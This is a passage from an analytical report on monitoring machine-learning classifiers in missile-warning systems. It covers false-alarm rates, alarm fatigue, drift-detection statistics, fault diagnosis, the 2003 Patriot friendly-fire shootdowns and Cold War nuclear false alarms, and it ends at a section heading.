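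Scoring each track separately avoids much of the dilemma, because familiar missiles would trigger few flags even in an attack. But the check would then cover only the classifier's ability to recognise missiles, not any judgement that those missiles constitute a nuclear attack.

### Making attacks familiar through simulation

Developers could instead simulate attacks and add them to the training data. Simulation works best where the physics is well understood. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes models that estimate the size of very small nuclear tests from the radiation their debris gives off. The researchers lacked experimental data, so they simulated 66 million radiation measurements. They suggest that even a small amount of real data could make the method more reliable.

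Developers could simulate a single missile's plume in a similar way and check the result against test launches. They have nothing comparable for a simulated nuclear war, which depends on the enemy's choices as well as on physics. SCSP (2025), an American think tank, has proposed running simulations of political risk thousands of times, with synthetic data, to study how conflicts might start. That could widen the range of attacks that planners consider, but the range would still depend on their assumptions. McDonnell and colleagues describe the same weakness in missile guidance, where software trained on an enemy's peacetime defences and the wartime defences that planners expect could fail against unexpected ones.

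Training the novelty detector on realistic simulated attacks would also weaken it as a safeguard against false alarms, because it would accept anything that resembled them. In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a live American warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. A novelty detector trained on similar simulations would probably have accepted the tape. A detector trained without simulated attacks would probably have flagged it, but would probably flag a real attack as well.

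## How often the check would raise a false flag

Nearly all the events checked by a novelty detector on a warning classifier would be harmless, so even a low rate of false novelty flags could produce hundreds of them for every track that is really new.

### Peacetime counts

Reim reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch the SBIRS satellites detect. Grim (2025), in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, gives the Space Force's two-year totals as thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events, a ratio closer to ten to one.

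The two figures probably count different things. Ground software may start and drop many tracks that are never recorded as an "event". The false tracks that Northrop Grumman's software cut by 80% may also not be the same as Reim's false alarms, so taking 80% off the 1,200 would not be a reliable way to estimate the new ratio.

False tracks are likely to become more common. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in 2024 that sensors produce more of them as they get more sensitive. Space Force personnel were already tracking thousands of potential missile incidents a month at the time.

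Real launches are common too. One squadron reported about 2,700 in 2024, or about seven a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor*. Shafran (2026) reports in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* that the center, in Colorado, processed more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches during one commander's tenure of about two years. That is ten or eleven missile events a day, but the period included several wars and a 76% surge in operations.

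Launches arrive unevenly, which a daily average doesn't show. During Iran's April 2024 attack, the squadron's alarm sounded 300 times. Forces News' *Ballistic missile spike ramps up threat facing UK troops deployed overseas* describes warning systems that used to handle up to three firings a month and now face volleys of 20 to 40 missiles. Three a month is far below the American squadron's seven a day, presumably because the British figure covers a narrower set of launches.

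### What Cold War commanders counted as a false alarm

Older records show how people sorted missile warnings. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, reproduces NORAD's count of the conferences its officers held about these warnings. Routine conferences dealt with ordinary missile displays. Officers called a second kind to evaluate a possible threat. If the threat still seemed real, they called a threat assessment conference. The next step would have been a missile attack conference with the president.

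| Year | Routine conferences | Evaluations of a possible threat | Threat assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years there were 17,796 routine conferences, 999 evaluations and six threat assessments. Marsh counts only the six threat assessments as false alarms. A routine conference usually followed the correct detection of a real launch, such as a Soviet test, and NORAD's staff resolved it without asking anyone senior for a decision.

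In an earlier simulation, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had instead counted every evaluation as a false alarm. Their definition gives 255 false alarms in 1983, while Marsh's gives none. Marsh thought the difference might affect their conclusion that accidental war was becoming more likely. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) later used NORAD's data to estimate that, if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

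Evaluations rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983, but Marsh did not think the warning system was getting worse. New, more sensitive sensors needed calibration and testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the rules for calling a conference. A count of novelty flags could mislead in the same way. If the number of tracks rose by 76%, false flags would rise by 76% too, even if every track was familiar.

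These historical figures are counts of possible missiles, not unfamiliar tracks, so none of them is a rate of false novelty flags. The number of tracks still matters, because the detector could wrongly flag each familiar one as novel.

### A month of 10,000 tracks

Suppose a warning classifier receives 10,000 tracks a month, and one of them is truly novel. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar tracks and catches 80% of novel ones, which is an FPR95 of 20%. In an average month, it raises

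false novelty flags = 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500

correct flags = 0.80 × 1 = 0.8

About one flag in 626 would therefore be for a track that is actually novel. Operators would see 16 or 17 flags a day, with one for a novel track every five or six weeks. The classifier may have labelled even that track correctly.

The detector in this example is good, with an AUROC of 96% if the scores of familiar and novel tracks follow bell curves of equal width. But most of its flags are wrong because novel tracks are rare.

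Operators could make the detector harder to trigger by lowering the threshold t. With the same bell curves, the results would be:

| Familiar tracks accepted | Novel tracks caught | False novelty flags per month | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,130 |
| 95% | 80% | 500 | 1 in 626 |
| 99% | 56% | 100 | 1 in 178 |
| 99.9% | 27% | 10 | 1 in 38 |
| 99.99% | 11% | 1 | 1 in 10 |

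Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the false novelty flags, but the detector then misses 44% of novel tracks instead of 20%. At 99.99%, operators would get about one flag a month, and nine out of ten flags would still be false. The detector would also miss almost all novel tracks.

A detector that catches 80% of novelties could wrongly flag only about 8 in 100,000 familiar tracks if half its flags are to be right. Under the same assumptions, that requires an AUROC of about 99.95%. The detector Inkawhich tested on radar images of military vehicles left out of training had an AUROC of 84%. With that AUROC and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar tracks, a detector would catch about 41% of novelties, and roughly one in 1,200 of its flags would be right.

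A flag is much more likely to be correct when unfamiliar tracks are common. Suppose a new satellite supplies 1,000 of the month's 10,000 tracks, and all of them look different from the training data. If the detector catches 80% of these, it raises 800 correct flags and 450 false ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. The detector is therefore much better at revealing a broad change in conditions than at picking out a single new missile.

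The 500 false novelty flags also seem less of a burden when compared with the work the classifier saves. If the software hides 80% of the false tracks that operators would otherwise see, and the detector brings back 5% of the hidden ones, the software still hides 76%. This comparison doesn't apply if the software only labels tracks and leaves them on the screen, as Stengel described, because operators then have to handle the flags on top of everything they already see.

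### How people respond to repeated false alarms

Checking 500 novelty flags a month would take only about 33 hours of staff time if two people each spent two minutes on every flag. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a two-person check for missile alerts, in which a tone sounds, one operator checks the track's path and profile, and a second experienced operator confirms it.

A more serious problem is alarm fatigue, in which people ignore alarms or respond to them less carefully after many that needed no action. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms to respond to while they worked on another task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true.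 If operators did the same with novelty flags, they would ignore nearly all of them, including the right one. But one true flag in 626 is far below the reliabilities tested, and a missile crew has orders to check the flags.

Evidence from medicine suggests that trained professionals also respond to alerts less often when they receive more of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied software reminders shown to clinicians. Acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, so busy visits or difficult patients may explain some of the drop.

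Air traffic control is a counterexample. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Although 45% were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing.

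A warning operator has a similar advantage with an ordinary missile alert, since the track's speed and direction are on the screen. A novelty flag is harder to check, because the operator cannot easily see whether the track's features were common in the training data. Air traffic controllers also had good reason to keep taking their alerts seriously, since more than half of them were true.

Even people who look at every flag may miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images, much as luggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A truly novel track would be rarer still among the flags.

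Airport security inserts fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners find something more often. Missile-warning crews could similarly practise on artificial novel tracks, but only on a system separate from the live one. The 1979 false alarm happened because a training tape was fed into the live system.

Missile-warning crews have described repeated alerts, but only for real missiles. One officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that hearing the tone 300 times was enough to cause lifelong nightmares. A lieutenant said the importance of the mission made it hard to lose focus. That may well be true when alerts often mean a missile is in the air, but it is weak evidence of how crews would treat a signal that is wrong more than 99% of the time.

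### Regional and strategic warning

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, says the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated" and defines two kinds of error for the crews of the regional system. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but the operator did not report.

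Regional commanders prefer speed over certainty, which they call "assured" warning. If a report turns out to be false, the crew must cancel it immediately by data message and by voice. The instruction allows "little room for error" in strategic warning.

The balance can also change with circumstances. In peacetime, an operator on the regional system has to take two actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site's commander may reduce this to one, which makes the crew slightly faster but removes a protection against releasing a report by accident.

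Regional warning can probably tolerate fewer false novelty flags, even though it can tolerate more false missile reports. A false missile report sends people to shelter unnecessarily. A false novelty flag makes the classifier withhold an answer and leaves the crew to check the track, which uses up the time that assured warning is meant to save. In an attack by 300 familiar missiles, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar tracks would flag about 15 of them, when the crew was busiest. One that accepts 99% would flag about three.

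Extra flags are easier to justify in strategic warning, because missing a novel input could do far more harm and an intercontinental missile usually leaves more time for a check than a short-range one. However, the flag must remain a request for a check. If a command centre began to treat it as a sign of attack, a detector that wrongly flags hundreds of tracks a month would undermine the unambiguous warning that the instruction requires.

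The same satellites and main control station serve both missions, so a single threshold for all their tracks would work badly for one mission. Engineers could set two thresholds and choose between them by launch point and direction. The threshold for strategic tracks would need its own calibration data, but there are far fewer of those tracks.

### Reducing the number of alerts

The simplest remedy is to group the flags. Many false novelty flags may have the same cause, such as sunlight reflecting off the same patch of sea every afternoon. If the month's 500 flags came from 40 recurring causes, software that grouped them by satellite, place and time would leave operators only 40 notices to check. But the flag for a new missile launched near one of those places could be grouped with the false ones, and the operator could dismiss them all together.

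Launch schedules could help with grouping. The 2011 instruction already distinguishes other missile events from planned American and Canadian launches and foreign launches that use their test ranges. Crews would know before launch the likely reason for a flag on a new commercial rocket. They should still keep the flag, because it correctly shows that the classifier was not trained on that rocket.

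Ranking flags lets operators examine the least familiar tracks first and stop when they run out of time, but by itself it is only another way of setting a threshold. In the bell-curve example, an operator who looked at the 100 lowest-scoring tracks each month would find the novel track about 56% of the time, much as in the 99% row of the table. Ranking also puts a sensor fault that produces an impossible speed ahead of a new missile that resembles an old one, because the fault scores lower, even though the missile is more important to find.

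A better ranking would also consider what happens if the classifier is wrong. A novel track that it labels "real" will reach an operator anyway, so the flag adds little. If the classifier hides the track as "false", the flag may be the last chance for someone to see it. Removing flags on tracks labelled "real" would not shorten the list much, because false tracks are far more common than launches. Location and direction could narrow it further. C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) describes operators using infrared data to see a missile's threat class and where it was heading. A flagged track that started near a known missile field could go to the top of the list, but a missile from an unexpected place, such as a submarine in an unusual part of the ocean, would then rank too low.

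The detector could also record its flags without alerting anyone. Engineers would review the log each day or week, look for changes in the rate, and save unusual tracks for retraining. The log would not cause alarm fatigue, and an enemy could not wear down the crew's attention by provoking flags. It would also quickly reveal a new satellite's effect on the data. In the 10,000-track example, chance alone would move the monthly total of false novelty flags by about 22 in either direction, so the 800 correct flags from the new satellite would be unmistakable.

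The same log could not warn the crew in time about the first launch of a new missile. One more flag among 500 would barely change the total, and the missile would land before an engineer read the entry. The crew therefore needs to see a flagged track sooner if the classifier is about to hide it. The least disruptive way is to leave the track on the operator's screen without the label "false" and without a special alarm. The operator would then judge it like any other track, and would not have to learn to trust an alarm that is almost always wrong.

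## From single flags to a duty status, and where the fault lies

To turn flags on single tracks into a duty status, someone has to look at many scores together and decide whether they still resemble those from the classifier's acceptance tests.

### Counting flags

The simplest method is to count flags. If the detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar tracks, then for a batch of 200 of them,

expected flags = 200 × 0.05 = 10

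standard deviation = √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

Anything from about 4 to 16 flags is therefore ordinary. Twenty is more than three standard deviations above the average, and familiar tracks would produce 20 or more flags in about 1 batch in 375. At 10,000 tracks a month, a batch of 200 arrives about every 14 hours, so an officer who investigated every batch with 20 or more flags would have one or two false alarms a year.

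A single unfamiliar track raises the count from 10 to 11, however strange it is. If the detector catches 80% of unfamiliar tracks, about 13 of the 200 tracks would have to be unfamiliar for the average to reach 20.

The calculation also assumes that the true flag rate is exactly 5%. Conformal calibration on 999 tracks can easily leave it at 6.4%, and about 3% of ordinary batches would then reach 20 flags, more than ten times the planned share. The calculation further assumes that flags are independent. If each reflection off the sea produced four odd tracks, the standard deviation would double to about six, and 20 flags would be unremarkable. The officer should therefore measure the normal spread over several months instead of relying on the formula.

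### Comparing whole batches

A count uses only one fact about each score, which is whether it fell below the threshold. A two-sample test compares all the scores in a recent batch with those in a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard version, works like this:

1. Engineers score 1,000 familiar tracks that they kept out of training.
2. They score the latest 200 tracks.
3. For every possible score v, they work out the share of each set that scored v or lower.
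4. They find the largest gap between the two shares, D = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 1.63 × √((1,000 + 200) / (1,000 × 200)) ≈ 0.126.

The constant 1.63 limits false alarms to about 1% of batches. If 30% of the reference tracks but 45% of the recent ones scored below some value, the gap would be 15 percentage points and the test would raise an alarm.

This test can catch faults that produce no flags. If a sensor froze and kept sending the same familiar-looking track, an officer watching for too many flags would see nothing wrong. But all 200 scores would be identical, which would make the gap at least 50 points. A single strange track among 200 moves the gap by at most half a point.

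Two batches can also have similar scores even though the tracks differ. To check for this, engineers can train a second classifier to tell recent tracks from old ones, then test it on tracks they held back. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. With 100 held-back tracks of each kind, accuracy above about 58% would be good evidence of a change. The features the second classifier relied on may then help engineers find the cause.

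### Testing after every track

Batch tests are slow, but running an ordinary test repeatedly produces false alarms. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Sequential tests account for repeated checking, so an officer can check after every track.

A common sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control. It keeps a running total S that starts at zero and changes with each track:

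S_new = max(0, S_old + w)

To detect a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 10%, engineers set w to the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the 10% rate divided by its probability at the 5% rate. A flagged track adds ln(0.10 / 0.05) ≈ 0.69 to the total, and an unflagged track adds ln(0.90 / 0.95) ≈ −0.054, so about 13 unflagged tracks cancel one flag. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of unflagged tracks doesn't delay the response to a later fault.

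Suppose the alarm sounds when S reaches 7. On familiar tracks, it would sound about once every 80,000 tracks, or every eight months in this example. If the flag rate doubled, it would sound after about 300 tracks on average, or nearly a day. If half of all tracks began raising flags, it would sound after about 22 tracks.

These tests are good at catching lasting changes, including drift (such as a sensor slowly losing sensitivity) and miscalibration (such as a threshold that flags 8% of familiar tracks instead of 5%). Like the daily or weekly log of flags, they cannot catch the first launch of a new missile. That launch's flag adds only 0.69 to the tests' running total, which has to reach 7 to raise an alarm, and lowering the alarm level to 0.69 would make every flag an alarm.

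A drift alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier is making more mistakes. In the Navy and Air Force radar experiment, the detector flagged more images under conditions where one network was more accurate. In missile warning, analysts can usually establish later whether a track was a launch, so they could keep the same kind of running total for confirmed errors, using the error rate from the acceptance tests in place of the 5%. That total would be much better evidence of unfitness than a count of flags, but it would arrive hours or days late.

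### One score, several possible faults

A drift alarm does not identify what has gone wrong. In *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023) point out that software does not wear out as a pump does, so they define a model's reliability by how closely its current inputs match its training data. This definition is useful for deciding when to stop relying on a model, but it does not explain why the inputs no longer match.

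Suppose the missile plumes seen by one satellite become 20% dimmer than those in the training data. An adversary may have introduced a cooler-burning engine, the sensor may have lost a fifth of its sensitivity, thin cloud may be absorbing a fifth of the light, or someone may have loaded the wrong calibration file into the ground software. The classifier receives the same numbers in each case, so the familiarity score is the same. A better scoring formula can't separate these causes, so the officer needs other evidence.

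A good first step is to replay a stored set of tracks and compare the classifier's answers and scores with those it gave during its acceptance tests. If the results differ, the software or the computer running it has changed. Feeding the same data in at earlier points in the processing chain can locate a fault upstream of the classifier, such as the failed computer chip that caused an American false alarm in 1980.

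Like practice tracks for crews, these test tracks belong on a separate copy of the system. Labels are a weaker safeguard. Under *SD 523-2* (2004), a U.S. Strategic Command directive on regional missile warning, exercise reports carry the label "EXER". Users who do not want them select "REAL" when they log on, but this works only if they have set up their equipment properly.

If the stored tracks produce the right answers, the sensor is the next thing to check. An infrared sensor can test itself by viewing a heat source of known temperature or a star of known brightness. If the star also looks 20% too dim, the sensor has probably lost sensitivity. A second satellite that sees the same missile at its usual brightness would support that diagnosis.

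Records of weather and solar activity can reveal a temporary disturbance. Suppose a batch of 200 tracks has 20 flags, and 14 of them came from the 40 tracks recorded while the Sun was near the edge of the sensor's view. The flag rate is 35% for those tracks and below 4%, which is normal, for the other 160. The likely cause is glare, similar to the reflected sunlight behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

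| Cause | Stored test tracks | Sensor self-test | Second satellite viewing the same event | Weather and solar records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered software | Wrong answers | Normal | Odd too, if it uses the same software | No match |
| Failing sensor | Right answers | Abnormal | Normal | No match |
| Temporary disturbance | Right answers | Usually normal | Often normal from another angle | Match |
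| New kind of missile | Right answers | Normal | Odd too | No match |

The table applies only when there is one fault at a time. A solar storm can also damage a sensor, and the flags would then continue after the storm passed.

### The status that warning crews already report

Warning crews already report a duty status for their equipment. According to Hayes, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction requires each unit in the regional warning system to rate its capability for every area it watches. The unit assesses its sensors, processors and communications, and the worst of the three sets the rating. This makes sense because a station with perfect sensors but no working link cannot warn anyone. For the infrared satellites, the top rating of "green" also requires two satellites to cover the whole area.

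If a change in this rating lasts more than two minutes, or the crew expects it to, they must immediately report the outage, its cause and the estimated time of return to service. The Missile Warning Center then tells the affected regional commands, and the crew reports again when the outage ends.

For strategic warning, the instruction instead rates each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers: green for at least 75%, yellow for 25% to just under 75%, and red for less than 25%. These ratings measure whether the equipment can observe and communicate, not whether a classifier's outputs are correct.

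Classifier fitness should have its own line in the report rather than become a fourth item in the regional rating, where the worst-of-three rule would suit it poorly. A station can still send warnings without its classifier, as long as operators can see the tracks. If a false drift alarm lowered the station's whole rating, commanders might discount warnings from a station that was working well.

The two-minute rule would also need adapting, because a dead link is obvious at once but the running total takes about a day to detect a doubling of the flag rate. The crew could still report the alarm within two minutes after it sounds and list the cause as unknown.

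The situation report in USSTRATCOM's 2004 directive may already contain much of the evidence for a diagnosis. It has entries for the software version, the start and end of each loss of capability, backup systems, anomalous events and weather. If it also included a daily flag count, an officer could see whether a rise in flags began with a software update or a storm.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

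During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot classified tracks using programmed rules rather than a trained model, but investigators faced the same problem of locating the fault.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

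The inquiry found faults in several places. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. This is equivalent to a model fault. The inquiry thought the rules should have been tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A novelty detector would probably not have helped, because a track that fits such a broad class looks familiar.

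The Tornado's electronic identification system also had a fault. Patriot sends an aircraft a coded signal and treats the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted mode had passed a ground crew test before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission.

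The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The planners who wrote the return procedures had also not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

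US Central Command gave a narrower account. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials said that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because the aircraft's transponder had failed, and its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. If that diagnosis led only to repairing the transponder, the broad rules would stay in place and the next aircraft with a failed transponder would face the same danger.

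The British diagnosis led to better checks. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a test signal with a controller after take-off, which would test the system with a known input under real conditions. He also wanted the cockpit warning to work for every kind of failure, which would make the self-test more complete.

Patriot's settings were also wrong for its wider operating conditions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the war and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack. A two-sample test comparing the first day's tracks with those expected in such an attack would have shown the mismatch, though it would not have singled out the Tornado.

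Commanders didn't need a statistical test to know that the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and they had warnings about the identification system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), earlier exercises had shown that too few aircraft could be positively identified. But no rule limited what Patriot was allowed to do in response to this known weakness.

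The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April, and accounts of the incident conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's finding that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each report of a missile made the operators more confident in the other reports.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, gives a different explanation: electromagnetic interference created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist, Patriot fired at it, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol suggests a specific mechanism, in which two similar radars in the same operating mode create a "ghost" target while tracking one aircraft.

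These explanations call for different repairs. If Patriot misread a real aircraft, engineers should change the classification rules. If two radars interfered, better rules might not help, and the batteries would need different radar settings or positions. Switching off one radar would test Postol's idea, since a ghost that depends on both should disappear, but a crew could hardly do that while apparently under attack. The agreement between the batteries was weak evidence because the same interference could have affected both.

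A different source of information can expose this kind of error. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a later incident in which an American cruiser in the Red Sea fired on American jets. The first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile.

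The Patriot case also shows how a partial suspension can fail. After the Tornado was lost, Hawley writes, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently only to prepare them, and the system fired by itself. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately Iraq fired no more of them.

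A warning classifier could cause a similar problem if an officer suspended it but the display software kept hiding the tracks it had labelled "false". Operators would believe they were seeing every track. Suspension has to cover anything that acts on the classifier's output.

### Retrain, repair or wait

An alarm should prompt engineers to diagnose the cause, because the right response depends on it. If the stored test tracks produce wrong answers, engineers should restore the approved software and test it again. If the cause is a new missile or a permanent new viewing angle, they need to retrain the classifier. Until they have finished, people should judge the affected tracks without the classifier's answers.

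If a sensor is failing, the right response is to repair or recalibrate it, or to stop using its data. Retraining the classifier would make things worse. If it were retrained on images that are 20% too dim, it would learn that dim plumes are normal, and correct images would be out of distribution once the sensor worked again.

If the cause is glare or a solar storm, the officer can usually wait. The suspension only needs to cover the affected satellite and area, and it can end when the disturbance does. But a disturbance that returns every spring belongs in the training data.

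Automatic retraining skips the diagnosis, which makes it appealing. *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) describes a detector that updates itself from the unlabelled images it receives in use. Across three kinds of medical scan, its FPR95 averaged 45% over the trial, compared with 57% for a standard detector that never updated. Some of that gain came from a better scoring formula. The detector also had many unfamiliar images to learn from. They made up 10% to 20% of the new images, a far higher share than new missiles would make up of a warning system's inputs.

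The greater difficulty for missile warning is that this detector uses its previous version to label the new images. If it accepted a slowly failing sensor's output as familiar, it would learn to treat the fault as normal. Engineers should therefore confirm what the new tracks are, and that the sensor was healthy, before using them for training.

If the officer cannot find the cause, the classifier should stay off duty for the affected tracks while engineers investigate, and the crew should save the raw sensor data from before and after the alarm. The Defense Science Board found that data from the Patriot incidents were often too limited to establish exactly what had failed.

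## What past nuclear false alarms show about human recognition

Officers at warning centres have had no novelty detectors, so they have had to judge whether an alarming display meant real missiles or unusual conditions. The best-known tests of their judgement are six false alarms between 1960 and 1995. The officers recognised all six as false, but mostly by checking information that a detector monitoring a classifier would never receive.

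### The Moon in 1960 and the Sun in 1967

In October 1960 (usually dated to the 5th), a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Officers soon realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, but a radar can place it much closer. A simple radar sends out pulses T seconds apart and assumes that each echo belongs to the latest pulse. If it has sent n more pulses before the echo returns, an object at distance R appears to be at

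apparent distance = R − n × cT/2

where c is the speed of light. With 30 pulses a second, cT/2 is 5,000 km. The Moon's echo returns after 76 more pulses, so the Moon seems to be 4,000 km away, a believable distance for a missile.

One reason for doubt, unrelated to the radar, was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack that day hard to believe. A novelty detector would probably have flagged the echoes too, because they lasted much longer than a missile's. But the radar had only just entered service, so a detector trained on its first few days of data would also have flagged many other signals. A few months later, the Moon's echoes would have been familiar, and engineers could have trained a classifier to label them harmless.

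On 23 May 1967, interference hit the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England at the same time. There were no missile tracks, but the interference looked like Soviet jamming, a possible first step in an attack, and commanders began preparing more aircraft for launch. Air Force forecasters who monitored the Sun had seen an enormous flare and told commanders that its radio waves could explain the interference. Their report arrived in time to keep the extra aircraft on the ground.

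In 1967, a detector that scored tracks would have had none to score. One that scored the raw radar signal would have correctly flagged the interference, but officers already knew that conditions were unusual. They needed to know whether the Soviet Union or the Sun was causing the interference, and only someone monitoring the Sun could tell them.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. The U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulation of World War III with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote four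 months later that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The best evidence on timing is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, preserved in a White House file, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious. Within sixty seconds, however, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies, because their centres also received data directly from the sensors. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them showed none.

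Brown said it took under six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took NORAD eight minutes from the first test data to express confidence that no attack was under way. The two figures may use different start and end points. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Gary Hart that officials there had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, a more favorable account of NORAD's performance than Brown's memo gives. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

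Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is said to have received a phone call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and to have been a minute from calling the president when another call cancelled the warning. This is the most famous detail of the November 1979 false alarm, but it may belong to a different one. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) place the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks more likely because that day's false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and was caused by a fault that replaced zeros with twos, which could easily produce the number 2,200. A later posting by the National Security Archive also gives the number on the November screens as 1,400.

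The November data are the hardest of the six cases for a novelty detector. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the display looked like an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. A detector trained on realistic simulations would probably have classed the display as normal, and one that scored only the satellites' tracks would have classed those as normal too. Neither would have detected that the display and the satellites disagreed.

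A detector that scored both together might have noticed. Suppose one number is the count of missiles on NORAD's display and the other is the count seen by the satellites. Engineers rescale each so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data. The two counts normally agree, so their correlation is 0.99. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a pair (a, b) from the centre is then

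(a² − 1.98ab + b²) / 0.0199

If both counts are one standard deviation above average, the result is about 1, which is unremarkable. If the display's count is one standard deviation above average and the satellites' count is one below, the result is 200, because that combination is unusual even though neither count is unusual alone.

This works only if the simulated attacks in the training data enter through the sensors, so that both counts rise together. If engineers fed simulations into the display alone, as happened by accident in 1979, the detector would treat a mismatch between the two counts as normal. A real war that had already blinded some satellites would also produce this mismatch.

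### The faulty chip of June 1980

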